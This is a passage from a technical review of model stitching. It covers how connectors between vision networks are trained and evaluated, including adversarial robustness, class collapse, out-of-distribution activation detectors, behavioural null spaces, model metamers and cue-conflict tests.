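| Non-robust → robust | lost after the first few layers | partly kept in the first few layers, lost from the middle on |
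| Robust → non-robust | kept only near the output | kept only near the output |

Two robust networks now matched at every cut, in both plain and robust accuracy. The results for α = 1 and α = 0.5 were nearly identical, perhaps because perturbed images produce larger losses and so dominate training even when they make up only half of it. The slight shift under self-stitching may have occurred because the original networks were trained with more sophisticated methods than the connector, and training the connector partly undid the effect of those methods.

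Since the self-stitched control now passes everywhere, the mixed pairs' failures are better evidence of a real difference. If a perturbation has already made a cat look like a dog in the front layers, an affine connector can't restore the distinction. That would explain why a non-robust front network fails from the middle on. At the first few cuts, the hybrid regained some robustness without losing plain accuracy, so the earliest layers of a non-robust network must contain some features a robust network can use.

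When the front network is robust and the cut is early, most of the hybrid's layers are non-robust and can amplify a small change in the activations they receive. The two stitching orders fail at opposite ends of the network, which is a reason to stitch in both directions, as Almudévar and Ortega recommend.

Balogh and Jelasity found similar patterns with three other architectures and three other datasets, though they ran each of these experiments only once. MNIST was a partial exception, because its hybrids kept more robustness when the front network was robust. Balogh and Jelasity suggest this is because robust MNIST networks learn to threshold the black background, an easy defence that removes much of the perturbation before it reaches the cut.

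### Collapse onto one class

Adversarial training of the connector can also fail in a way that looks like partial success. When Balogh and Jelasity stitched two non-robust networks with α = 1, the hybrid's robust accuracy was higher than the original networks' 0% because it assigned most images to a single class.

Training on only perturbed images leads the connector to ignore the image because doing so gives a lower loss. If the connector's matrix W is zero, it passes on the same activation b for every image, so no perturbation can change the output. With ten equally common classes, a constant output that gives each class a probability of 0.1 has a cross-entropy of 2.30 nats. A non-robust network under attack is often confidently wrong, and if it gives the right class a probability of 0.001, its loss is 6.9 nats.

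On a ten-class task, a hybrid that always predicts the same class keeps its 10% accuracy under attack, while an accurate but non-robust hybrid has a robust accuracy of 0%. Ranking by robust accuracy alone would put the constant predictor first. A robust accuracy near 10% is therefore not evidence that any robust feature has passed from the first network to the second.

Mixing in unaltered images favors a connector that keeps the classes apart. With α = 0.5, a hybrid with a loss of 0.3 on unaltered images beats the constant output as long as its loss on perturbed images stays below 4.3. At later cuts, the hybrid of two non-robust networks recovered its plain accuracy, but its robust accuracy stayed close to zero. Early cuts still performed poorly. Balogh and Jelasity infer that, near the output, a connector that is good for plain accuracy is also a local optimum of the adversarial objective,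 meaning that small changes to it don't reduce the loss. They conclude that α = 0.5 is the better setting for mixed pairs.

They detected the collapse by measuring the share of predictions that went to the most-predicted class. This share rose well above 10% for the collapsed hybrids, but not for pairs of robust networks, even with α = 1. Plain accuracy also falls towards 10% as a hybrid collapses. Reports of robust accuracy should always include at least one of these two figures.

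Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) repeated these pairings with other training objectives in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, an earlier version of their paper on invariance. Label matching and output matching on perturbed images again gave hybrids of non-robust networks some robust accuracy while lowering their plain accuracy. They describe these objectives as fabricating alignment. The class counts from the 2023 experiments suggest that collapse accounts for at least part of the effect.

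Connectors trained to match the receiving network's activations behaved better. Athanasiadis and colleagues tried matching at the cut alone, and matching at the cut and at the later layers up to the one before the classifier. In both cases, plain and robust accuracy mostly changed smoothly from one network's level to the other's. This is what one would expect, because a constant activation is a poor match for activations that vary from image to image. There was one clear failure. With a non-robust front, a robust receiving network and only perturbed images, both methods fell to chance at the last cut. (Their later re-examination of robust and non-robust pairs comes up below, under tests on inputs that separate cues.)

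### Why robustness survives near the output

Balogh and Jelasity attribute the success of late cuts to clustering. They plotted the activations of a robust and a non-robust network in two dimensions and found that, in both, images of the same class form tighter groups towards the output. They argue that late layers depend mainly on the abstract task of sorting inputs into ten classes, which is the same for every network they tested.

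The geometry that lets one affine map relocate ten clusters also helps explain robustness. If a perturbation can't push an image out of its cluster in the front network, a connector that moves the whole cluster will usually take the perturbed image to the right place too. The stitched network is then about as robust as its front network, whichever network supplies the last layers.

To test the explanation, they stitched CIFAR-10 networks to networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. When they trained the connector on the front network's dataset, the other network's last layers could replace the front network's own with little loss of plain accuracy. This worked better when the front network was robust. The result supports the clustering account, though the evidence comes from the cuts just before the last one, because stitching at the last cut is only a linear probe.

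They also tried to reconstruct photographs from the activations just before the classifier, by searching for an image that would produce the same activations. This search recovers a recognisable picture from a robust network but not from a non-robust one. A hybrid with six robust blocks followed by two non-robust ones gave recognisable pictures, perhaps better than those from the full robust network. This was a judgement by eye on a small sample, but it suggests that the last two blocks of a non-robust network can pass on fine detail when they receive it.

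Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, reached a compatible conclusion without stitching. They retrained different parts of several networks on adversarial data and found that retraining only the later layers did not make a network robust. They associate the weakness with the early layers, which extract simple features. Cianfarani and colleagues (2022), whose work Balogh and Jelasity discuss, found instead that perturbed and unaltered images have similar early activations even in non-robust networks, which would suggest that the damage occurs in later layers. Both findings can be true if the early layers pass on a small change that later layers amplify.

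High robust accuracy at a late cut mostly reflects the front network. It can occur even when the connector is deliberately trained to compensate, as when a robust network is stitched to itself at the last cut and the connector is trained on labels shifted by one. If the rows of the final weight matrix are linearly independent, a connector exists that moves each class score to the next class, which changes every answer the network gives. Every image that withstood attack before still does, so plain and robust accuracy against the shifted labels exactly equal the original figures.

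### Similarity in which respect, and to which network

Balogh and Jelasity conclude from their results that, in general, similarity is meaningful only with respect to a stated property. Two representations can be similar with respect to accuracy but very different with respect to robust accuracy. The robust networks of Klabunde and colleagues, which were not stitched, fit this view because they have similar representations but make different predictions.

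A success criterion must name the property being tested and say which network the hybrid should match on it. Balogh and Jelasity allow the hybrid to resemble either the front or the receiving network. They count a robust front joined to non-robust last layers as a success because the hybrid recovers the front network's robustness. If the claim is that stitching preserves the receiving network's behaviour, the same result is a failure. The receiving network has a robust accuracy of 0%, so for every image there is some perturbation that makes it wrong. If the hybrid's robust accuracy were 50%, then for at least half of the images it would stay right under a perturbation that makes the receiving network wrong.

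Robust accuracy, like relative accuracy, is an average, so two networks can have the same score but withstand attacks on different images. If each scores 55%, the images on which both succeed may make up as little as 10% of the test set. An evaluator could check for this by computing perturbations against the receiving network, giving the same perturbed images to the hybrid, and checking whether it makes the same mistakes. This would be especially useful for two non-robust networks, because a robust accuracy of 0% for both doesn't show whether they share the same weak points. The self-stitched control is still necessary because the connector can also change a network's weak points.

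### Natural corruptions and distribution shift

Most images that a network gets wrong in practice are blurred, badly lit or unlike the training images, rather than altered by an attacker. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) describes standard collections that researchers use to test networks on such images. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C apply 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, each at five severities. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs collected by imitating ImageNet's method. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76% on ImageNet to 63% on ImageNetV2.

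No stitching study seems to have used the corruption collections to judge compatibility. *Stitching for Neuroevolution* (2024) includes ImageNetV2 in its experiments, but its aim is to build useful new networks from existing ones. Smith and colleagues stitched networks on stylised pictures, but they trained the connector on those pictures too, so the experiment did not test it on an unfamiliar kind of image.

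Mai and colleagues come closer to testing a connector on unfamiliar data. They trained connectors between DINOv2 and SigLIP2 on 1.1 million general images, using the receiving model's final features as the target. They then tested the hybrids on satellite photographs and on animal species, fitting only a new linear classifier for each task. On the satellite images, accuracy was within one percentage point of that of connectors trained on that dataset (53.8% against 54.7% in one direction, 50.0% against 50.8% in the other). On the species images, it was equal or slightly better. A connector that had learned only the quirks of one dataset should have done worse. However, these results are for a cut after layer 22 of 24, where stitching is easiest, and they don't show whether the hybrid fails on the same images as the receiving model.

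Corruption tests would add information to adversarial ones, because a network can resist adversarial attacks and still do poorly on corrupted inputs. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) reports that a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, was less accurate on common corruptions than a normally trained one. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) also finds that adversarially trained networks do worse on some corruptions, such as changes in contrast, and that robustness to artificial corruptions doesn't bring robustness to real changes in the data. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) points out that a network that tolerates changes in colour may still fail when the background changes, so one kind of shift can't represent them all.

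Corruptions also work for ordinary networks, which cannot be compared on robust accuracy because theirs is zero. Testing 15 corruptions at five severities gives each network a profile of 75 accuracies. An evaluator could train the connector on unaltered images only, then check whether the hybrid's profile is closer to the receiving network's or the front network's. If the receiving network is accurate on blurred images but inaccurate on noisy ones, a hybrid that preserves its behaviour should be too. The self-stitched control would show how much of any difference the connector alone causes.

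## Whether the activations passed on resemble the receiving network's own

Accuracy, agreement, divergence and robustness are all measured from a stitched network's outputs. But the later layers of the receiving network g, written g_late, can give the same output for very different activations, so a connector could succeed by producing activations that g never produces itself. To check for this, researchers compare the connector's output, T(f_early(x)), with g's own (native) activation, g_early(x).

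### Measuring the distance at the cut

Hernandez and colleagues tested their "hacking" hypothesis, which is that connectors find different representations that give similar results. They trained one set of connectors on labels and another by direct matching, then measured how far each set's outputs were from the native activations. If the label-trained connectors were hacking the receiving network, their mean squared error should have been many orders of magnitude larger than that of the directly matched connectors. For layers at the same depth, it was about 3 times larger in one of their four sets of results and about 300 times larger in another. They concluded that these differences were not large enough to confirm the hypothesis.

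Raw squared error is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the activations. The average errors in this experiment ranged from about 0.001 to more than 100,000. The direct-matching connectors were also a poor reference, because their hybrids had low accuracy even after 30 passes through the data, while the label-trained connectors had only four passes. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that only a few directions in the activations matter for the task and that direct matching has no information about which ones.

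They also connected intermediate layers to the first layer of a receiving network, which takes an image as input, so that they could view the connector's output as a picture. The pictures lost detail as the intermediate layers got deeper but showed no other clear pattern.

### A detector for unfamiliar activations

In their paper on direct matching, Balogh and Jelasity used a trained detector instead of distance to test whether the connectors' outputs were out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the activations the receiving network produces for its usual images. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten ViT-Tis (small vision transformers) on CIFAR-10, then stitched layers within each network and between networks of the same type.

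Each layer of each network got its own detector, built in three steps:

1. Train a separate, full-sized classifier to predict an image's class from the native activation at that layer.
2. Fine-tune it to give a low "energy" to native activations for CIFAR-10-like images and a high energy to native activations for unrelated images.
3. Use it to calculate the energy of the connector's outputs for CIFAR-10 images.

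The energy of an activation a is

energy(a) = −log Σ exp(s_c(a))

where s_c(a) is the detector's score for class c, before conversion to a probability, and the sum runs over the classes. Energy is low when at least one class score is high. Fine-tuning pushed the energy below −25 for familiar activations and above −7 for unrelated ones. That corresponds to a top class score of roughly 25 in the first case and less than 7 in the second.

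The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well energy separates stitched from native activations. It is the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has higher energy than a randomly chosen native one. A value of 0.5 means that energy separates the two kinds no better than chance, and 1 means that every stitched activation has higher energy than every native one.

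With label matching, relative accuracy was mostly excellent, but the AUROC was close to 1 for most pairs of layers. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to the same layer of another network. In the transformers, and towards the end of the ResNets, even corresponding layers often gave out-of-distribution activations. With direct matching, hybrids were accurate only when their activations resembled the receiving network's own.

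Balogh and Jelasity started each label-trained connector from the direct-matching solution, which is the identity when a layer is stitched to itself. Training on labels then moved the connector away from a perfect match, so it did not simply fail to find the native activations.

They also ruled out resizing between grids of different sizes as the cause. In a custom ResNet whose grids were all the same size, label matching still joined distant layers accurately using out-of-distribution activations.

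An AUROC near 1 proves that the two sets of activations differ, because some function of the activations separates them. An AUROC near 0.5 is weaker evidence that they are alike, because the detector was trained on unrelated images, without any stitched activations, and may miss the peculiarities of a connector. In a ResNet, for example, each block ends by setting negative numbers to zero, so its native activations contain none. An affine connector can output negative numbers, and a detector that tested for them might identify even a good direct-matching connector.

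AUROC also measures how reliably a difference can be detected, not how large it is. It can be 1 even for a tiny shift, if the shift affects every stitched activation and native activations hardly vary in that direction.

### Which layer is most like itself?

Balogh and Jelasity compared pairs of layers to run a basic check on similarity scores. Each layer should be most similar to itself within its own network, and to the layer at the same depth in a network that differs only in its random starting weights. The table shows how often the expected layer was rated most similar under each score. The bottom row gives the rate for random guessing among eight ResNet blocks or twelve transformer blocks.

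| Score | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Different networks, ResNet-18 | Different networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative accuracy after label matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Relative accuracy after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Error at the cut after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Random guess | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

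Label matching failed for 29 of the 80 ResNet layers and 91 of the 120 transformer layers, even though a perfect connector existed in every case. The check considers only which score is highest, so a layer that scores 1.000 with itself and 1.001 with another layer counts as a failure. Label matching gives high scores to many pairs, so some of the failures may be near-ties. The AUROC results don't have this weakness.

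Direct matching always passes the same-network check because an identity connector reproduces the native activations exactly. Comparing different networks is harder, and direct matching did only slightly better than chance on transformers when scored by accuracy. It is more conservative than label matching, but it does not reliably find corresponding layers in every architecture.

### Rank as a weaker check

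Smith and colleagues used a simpler measure, the numerical rank of their hybrids' activations just after the first receiving layer. This is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary appreciably. They calculated the variance along each principal direction and counted the directions with at least a thousandth of the largest variance, or about 3% of the largest standard deviation.

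If two front networks stitch equally well into the shape network but produce different ranks there, the receiving layers are not processing the two sets of activations in an equivalent way. Smith and colleagues found a clear gap of this kind before the second and third blocks, between a hybrid with the shape network in front and one whose front network had learned from digits with matching background colours. Clustered noise also produced a different rank from learned representations, so rank can give a result for noise, where agreement is undefined.

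But a difference in rank doesn't prove that the front networks learned different things. Rank also changed when Smith and colleagues stitched the shape network to itself, so the connector alone can cause a difference. Equal ranks are even weaker evidence of similarity, because two sets of activations can vary in the same number of directions without sharing any of them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that equal ranks would not show that the receiving network processes two representations in the same way.

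A rank that counts directions by their variance may also leave out low-variance directions that matter to the later layers and include high-variance ones that do not. Csiszárik and colleagues restricted connectors to a limited number of directions and found that the size of a principal component does not correspond directly to how much useful information it carries.

### Directions the later layers ignore

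An unfamiliar activation is not necessarily a problem. Suppose the cut leaves three numbers, and the next layer multiplies them by the matrix

W = [1 1 0; 0 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The layer adds the first two numbers and, separately, the last two. For the native activation h = (2, 1, 0), the result is (3, 1).

Take v = (1, −1, 1). Both sums are zero, so Wv = 0 and v lies in the null space of W. If a connector outputs h + 5v = (7, −4, 5) instead of h, applying W still gives (3, 1), and no measure that depends only on this result can detect the change. Yet the connector's output is about 8.7 units from h, which is only 2.2 units long. Its value of x₁ − x₂ + x₃ is 16. If that value is always close to 1 for native activations, a detector could perfectly separate them from this output.

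Another connector outputs (2, 0.5, 0), only 0.5 units from h. The next layer then gives (2.5, 0.5). If the network picks a class based on whether the second number exceeds 0.8, its answer changes. The squared error under direct matching is 75 for the harmless connector and 0.25 for the harmful one, so direct matching wrongly ranks the harmful connector as better.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, extend this idea from one matrix to all the remaining layers. Their "behavioural null-space" contains every shift v for which

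g_late(a + v) = g_late(a)

for all activations a in a chosen set. The definition has to cover all of g_late because ResNets and transformers add a layer's input to its output, so a direction that the next matrix ignores can still reach later layers. The ignored space can be large, as in the earlier example of a ten-class network whose output depends on only nine of 512 directions.

The choice of set also matters, because a shift that is harmless on ordinary test images may not be harmless on unusual ones. Grant and colleagues show that a shift can have no effect in some contexts and change the answer in others.

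Ignored directions cause more problems when scoring a connector than when fitting it. When linear regression gives the direct-matching solution, each direction is fitted independently, so an error in an ignored direction does not worsen the fit in the important ones. The connector that best predicts the native activations also gives the best affine prediction of what W will compute from them. This no longer holds exactly if the next layer combines neighbouring positions or applies a nonlinear function, or if gradient descent stops before reaching the regression solution. Hernandez and colleagues' explanation for their low accuracies depends on at least one of these complications.

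A direct-matching connector can be useful even if its error at the cut is an unreliable measure. Balogh and Jelasity compared layers from many networks and checked whether the hybrid's accuracy and the error at the cut each tracked differences in linear-probe accuracy. Across two architectures and three datasets, the hybrid's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.98 with those differences. The correlation for the error at the cut was as high as 0.98 but was indistinguishable from zero for ResNets on ImageNet. Running the later layers therefore made the measure much more dependable, though linear-probe accuracy only measures how well labels can be recovered.

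A small error at the cut can also grow in later layers. Mai and colleagues trained connectors between large vision models to match activations at the cut, which reduced the distance there to around 0.001. The distance between the final features was substantially larger, especially for early cuts, probably because the frozen layers amplified the mismatch. When they trained the connectors to match the final features instead, the final distance fell sharply for early cuts, and the distance at the cut stayed about as low as before.

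### When unfamiliar activations do harm

Some unfamiliar activations switch on parts of the network that stay inactive on normal inputs. Grant and colleagues call these parts hidden pathways and give an example with three units, two classes and four native activations. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class-B activation makes the network output "A", as expected, but in one case that output comes entirely from a unit that is zero for every native activation.

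In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from native activations can identify such cases. They studied interventions, in which a researcher replaces an activation inside a network and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. Stitching also replaces an activation, so it raises a similar question. In four language models, they planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

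In a preliminary experiment with a small classifier, three distance measures could not separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. At the threshold that caught 90% of the harmful shifts, they also flagged at least 93% of shifts in directions the classifier ignored. In the language models, on a task that required choosing "he" or "she", two of these measures did worse than chance at detecting successes that relied on a planted pathway (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46). The harmful activations were, if anything, closer to native ones than the activations from genuine successes were.

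Liu and Chen got better results from a test on later layers. They limited each later neuron to the range it shows on natural inputs with the same answer and measured how much of the network's preference for that answer this removed. The AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

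These pathways were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often stitched networks use similar ones. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions showed heavy reliance on neurons outside their normal ranges. But optimisation makes the problem more likely. Liu and Chen used gradient descent to find an intervention on the pronoun task. When the planted pathways were visible in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of the intervention's successes relied on them. Label matching also uses gradient descent to find whatever activations give the right answer.

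An evaluator could apply the same test to a stitched image classifier by limiting each neuron in g_late to its range on images that g assigns to the same class, then measuring how much accuracy the hybrid loses. A loss much larger than that of a self-stitched control would suggest that the connector relies on abnormal activity. Nobody seems to have tried this with stitched networks.

### Matching the later layers as well

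Athanasiadis and colleagues designed functional latent alignment to be less strict than direct matching and less permissive than the output-based objectives. It trains the connector to reproduce the receiving network's activations at the cut and at later layers, up to the one before the classifier. Let z_l(x) be the native activation at layer l, and let ẑ_l(x) be the activation at the same layer in the hybrid. If the cut is at layer j and the network has k layers, the quantity to minimise, averaged over training images, is

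Σ C_l ‖ẑ_l(x) − z_l(x)‖ / ‖z_l(x)‖, summed over l = j, …, k − 1

The weights C_l are non-negative and sum to 1. Dividing by the size of the native activation keeps layers with large activations from dominating. The method uses neither labels nor output probabilities.

By default, the weights are equal. Athanasiadis and colleagues match only the layers where they also stitch. For a ResNet-18 cut after the third of its eight blocks, the sum has six terms, each weighted one sixth. At the last cut, only one term remains, so the objective is direct matching with a relative error.

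An error in an ignored direction now counts at the cut but not at later layers that it never reaches, which reduces the penalty without removing it. In the three-number example, with equal weights on the cut and the next layer, the harmless connector scores (3.87 + 0)/2 = 1.94. The harmful one has a relative error of 0.22 at both layers and scores 0.22. Lower is better, so the connector that changes the answer still ranks first. The definition also allows a weight of zero at the cut, which would reverse the order. The final-feature training used by Mai and colleagues comes close to putting all the weight on the last layer.

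Liu and Chen's interventions provide some independent support for matching later layers. On GPT-2, they penalized later activations that were far from natural ones. With the penalty, the share of successes on the pronoun task that relied on a planted pathway visible in individual neurons fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty worked less well when they barred the search from the directions that carried the genuine signal. The search then succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied on a planted pathway.

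### Familiar activations with the wrong content

An activation can look just like one of the receiving network's own and still be wrong for the image that produced it. In the network stitched to itself with shifted labels, a connector at a late cut could send each digit's activations to the region where g's activations for the next digit normally lie. The activations would still form the ten usual clusters in roughly the usual proportions, so a detector's AUROC could be close to 0.5 even though almost every answer had changed. Smith and colleagues did not check whether their connectors worked this way, and a test that compares the two sets of activations as a whole could not rule it out.

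The same problem can be seen in autoencoders. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) tested variational autoencoders, whose training regularises the codes they produce for images. The experiment joined the encoder from one training run to the decoder from another, without a connector. The codes were incompatible, but the decoder still produced what the paper calls "wrong but semantically meaningful reconstructions".

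Smith and colleagues trained a connector to do something similar when they joined a clothing encoder to a digit decoder. In one version, they paired each clothing code with a digit code to minimize the total distance between pairs, then trained the connector to bring each pair closer together. The resulting digits were clearer than when they paired the images by class. The connector had learned to produce convincing digit codes, although no particular digit is the correct output for an image of clothing.

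An evaluator has to compare T(f_early(x)) with g_early(x) for the same image to detect wrong content, as direct matching does. The energy detector can't do this because its input doesn't identify the image an activation came from. But even a paired comparison can overrate a connector, because one that outputs only the average native activation for each class may still have a fairly small error.

A within-class score, like the one proposed earlier for output probabilities, would reveal this:

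1 − [average ‖ẑ_l(x) − z_l(x)‖²] / [average ‖z_l(x) − z̄_l,k‖²]

Here z̄_l,k is the average native activation at layer l for the image's class, k. This score has the same scale as the earlier one and is also untested. Calculating it at several later layers as well as at the cut would limit the influence of directions the receiving network ignores. The score should be low when the colour network is stitched into the shape network, for the same reason as the earlier score.

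## Tests on inputs that separate networks using different cues

Most of the comparisons so far use images in which all the cues indicate the same class, so a colour network, a shape network and a hybrid of the two can all give the same answers. To tell the networks apart, an evaluator has to change the images so that the cues indicate different classes.

### A seven on a red background

In Smith and colleagues' coloured digits, every 0 has a red background and every 1 has a green one. Given a 7 on a red background, the shape network should output "7" and the colour network should output "0".

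In the hybrid with the colour network in front and the shape network behind, the connector learned from ordinary images, in which every red digit was a 0. It therefore turns the front network's activations for red into activations that the later layers classify as 0. The hybrid should classify the red 7 as 0, while the intact shape network still classifies it as 7. On ordinary test images both are nearly always right, so they nearly always agree.

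Ten digits and ten background colours give 100 combinations, and the cues conflict in 90 of them. If the colours are assigned at random, a hybrid that follows only colour will agree with an accurate shape network on about 10% of images, while one that follows only shape will agree on nearly all. Smith and colleagues trained their shape network on such images, so this test of their hybrids would need no new data. The most informative result would be the share of conflicting images on which the hybrid follows the shape, the colour or neither. The shape network stitched to itself needs the same test, because its connector probably learned to use the background too.

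The connector can also be trained on images in which colour and shape conflict, but this changes what the test measures. If the connector is trained on ordinary images, the test measures what that connector learned. Training it on images with random backgrounds makes colour unhelpful, so the hybrid can succeed only if the front layers pass on enough information about shape. A colour network whose early layers pass on some shape information might fail with the ordinary connector and do fairly well with the retrained one.

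Cue-conflict images are easy to interpret, but the evaluator has to know the cues in advance, and nobody has a complete list of the cues that predict a photograph's class. An alternative is to use the front network to find what to change, by searching for images that look different but produce the same activation in that network.

### Images that one network can't tell apart

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, call such images identically represented inputs. An image x′ counts as identically represented to x by a network f, up to some chosen layer, if

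‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖ ≤ δ

for some small δ. Exact equality is hard to achieve, so researchers accept a near match. They make x′ by optimisation:

1. Record the activation f(x) for a real image x.
2. Fill a new image x′ with random pixel values.
3. Calculate how each pixel affects the distance between f(x′) and f(x), change the pixels slightly to reduce it, and repeat. The network's weights stay fixed.

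In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) use the same procedure and call the results model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. If the activations match at one layer, they match at every later layer, so the network also gives both images the same class. They can still differ at earlier layers. Feather and colleagues accept a metamer only if its activations match the original's far better than those of randomly paired natural examples match each other, and the network gives it the same class as the original.

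If a network used only colour, a metamer of a red 0 would be red and might contain no digit. Feather and colleagues tested ten standard vision networks and found that people's recognition of metamers fell to near chance for those generated from the latest layers, many of which looked like noise. Each network still recognised its own metamers as well as the original images, but other networks tended to misclassify the ones that people couldn't recognise. Feather and colleagues infer that each network has its own invariances (changes to the input that leave its activations the same) beyond those the task requires.

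In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) start the search from a photograph of a different class instead of noise. A companion article, *a better index of similarity*, explains why by imagining one network that recognises cats by their ears and another that recognises them by their tails. Photographs of cats usually show both, so the two networks look alike. If the search starts from a picture of a toucan and tries to match the tail network's activation for a cat, it should produce a toucan with a cat's tail, which the ear network will not respond to. Across nine ImageNet architectures, the average similarity was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on these inverted images.

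Klabunde and colleagues found that inverted images from ordinary networks look almost exactly like the starting photograph, although the network represents them as the other class. Only robust networks produced images with recognisable parts of the target.

Nanda and colleagues measured how much two networks share their invariances. They used one ResNet-18 to make substitutes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, then checked how another ResNet-18 responded to them. The similarity scores in the table are linear CKA, which measures how closely two sets of activations correspond and is 1 for a perfect match. All the activations come from the layer just before the classifier.

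| Substitutes made for → tested on | Similarity of the two networks on ordinary images | Similarity of the tested network's activations for originals and substitutes | Same prediction by both networks on substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary, different random start | 0.97 | 0.56–0.61 | 35–52% |
| Robust → robust, different random start | 0.94 | 0.93–0.94 | 89–90% |
| Robust → ordinary | 0.54 | 0.51 | 56% |
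| Ordinary → robust | 0.54 | 0.41 | 14% |

The top row matters most for stitching. Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights look almost identical on ordinary images but disagree on about half or more of the substitutes. A test built on the substitutes will therefore be strict even for networks that most researchers would call alike.

Nanda and colleagues also tried a much stricter test, searching for substitutes that keep one network's activation fixed while changing the other's as much as possible. Similarity then dropped below 0.1 for every pair, including the robust ones. Such worst-case images are therefore little use for comparing pairs, and the rest of the analysis used the substitutes made from noise.

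### Training the connector on substitute images

Shared invariances alone don't show that one representation can replace another. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network that gives the same output for every input shares every invariance of any other network. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore combine the substitutes with stitching. Their requirement, forward–backward compatibility, is that for every pair of inputs the front network represents identically at the cut, the receiving network's layers should process the stitched activation much as the intact receiving network processes its own.

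For example, suppose f(x) = |x|, g(x) = x, and all ordinary inputs are positive. The connector T(a) = a makes f reproduce g perfectly on every ordinary input. But f gives 3 and −3 the same value, and g doesn't. If an evaluator replaces each training input with its negative, the connector learns T(a) = −a and gives the wrong answer for every ordinary input. If g(x) were 2|x| + 1 instead, the replacement would make no difference, because g wouldn't depend on the sign either.

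The procedure for real networks works in the same way:

1. For each training image x, make a substitute x′ that the front network represents almost identically at the cut. Athanasiadis and colleagues start from noise and take 200 optimisation steps.
2. Train the connector on the substitutes. The targets come from the intact receiving network's response to x′, not to x.
3. Run the hybrid on ordinary test images and measure its agreement probability with the receiving network (the per-input overlap of output probabilities described earlier).

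For each pair, they also trained a connector on the original images, as in standard stitching. Both connectors started from the same direct-matching solution, fitted to 500 original images, so the starting point doesn't explain any difference in their final scores.

Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four front networks into one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The first was the receiving network itself, and the second differed from it only in its random start. They trained the third network's layers without labels using SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar activations to altered versions of the same image, and then added a classifier. The fourth was trained on CIFAR-10 images marked with a pixel whose colour revealed the class. The fourth network clearly relied on the marks, because its accuracy was barely above chance without them. The receiving network was trained without the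 marks and did about equally well with or without them. When the pixel-trained network was in front, the connector's training images and the test images carried marks, so that both networks' cues were available.

With standard stitching, all four front networks scored high at deep cuts, whichever objective was used to train the connector. Output matching, direct matching and functional latent alignment (which matches activations at the cut and in later layers) all failed to distinguish the pixel-trained network from the others. So the problem that Smith and colleagues found with label matching also affects objectives that use the receiving network's own outputs or activations.

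With every substitute objective except label matching, the score for the pixel-trained network quickly fell to chance as the cut moved deeper. The decline was least steep for the identical network and became steeper for the network with a different random start, the SimCLR network and the pixel-trained network, in that order. Athanasiadis and colleagues regard this order as correct. Its two ends are known by construction, since a network shares every cue with itself and the pixel-trained network demonstrably uses a different one. The order of the middle two is only expected.

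Results were similar for VGG-16, for small and large vision transformers, and for higher-resolution images in 100 classes. Under direct matching, the pixel-trained network sometimes scored low at shallower cuts, even with standard stitching, but its score recovered by the deepest layers.

### Why label matching misses the mismatch

Because f(x′) is almost equal to f(x), the hybrid gives nearly the same output for both images whatever its connector does. Replacing x with x′ therefore affects training mainly through the target.

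| Objective | Loss on a substitute x′ | Approximately equal to | Depends on how g responds to x′? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | CE(y, h(x′)) | CE(y, h(x)) | no |
| Output matching | CE(g(x′), h(x′)) | CE(g(x′), h(x)) | yes |
| Direct matching | ‖T(f_early(x′)) − g_early(x′)‖ | ‖T(f_early(x)) − g_early(x′)‖ | yes |

Under label matching, x′ keeps the label of the original, so the loss hardly changes and training should produce nearly the same connector. If the substitutes were exact, the two losses would be identical, and no amount of extra training data could show how the receiving network responds to the new images.

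Suppose the front network relies on colour and the receiving network on shape. The substitute for a blue 7 might be a blue image without a recognisable digit. Label matching still trains the connector to turn blue into "7", whereas output matching trains it to reproduce whatever the shape network outputs for that image, which could be "1" or "8". Given an ordinary blue 7, a hybrid trained by output matching will probably output one of those digits, while the shape network will output "7".

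Almudévar and Ortega's definition of functional similarity has the same limitation because it uses only information about the label. If a change to the input doesn't affect the front network's activation or the assigned label, the definition doesn't capture that the receiving network would respond differently.

### Permuting the marks

A connector can also exploit a cue that neither original network uses. To measure this, Athanasiadis and colleagues took a front network trained on ten ImageNet classes and stitched it into the CIFAR-10 network. They trained the connector on CIFAR-10 images with marks that revealed the class. Neither network had been trained on images with these marks, so any reliance on them must come from the connector.

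They then compared two versions of the test set, one with the usual marks and one with the marks permuted across classes, so that a cat might carry the mark for a lorry:

excess agreement = agreement probability with the usual marks − agreement probability with permuted marks

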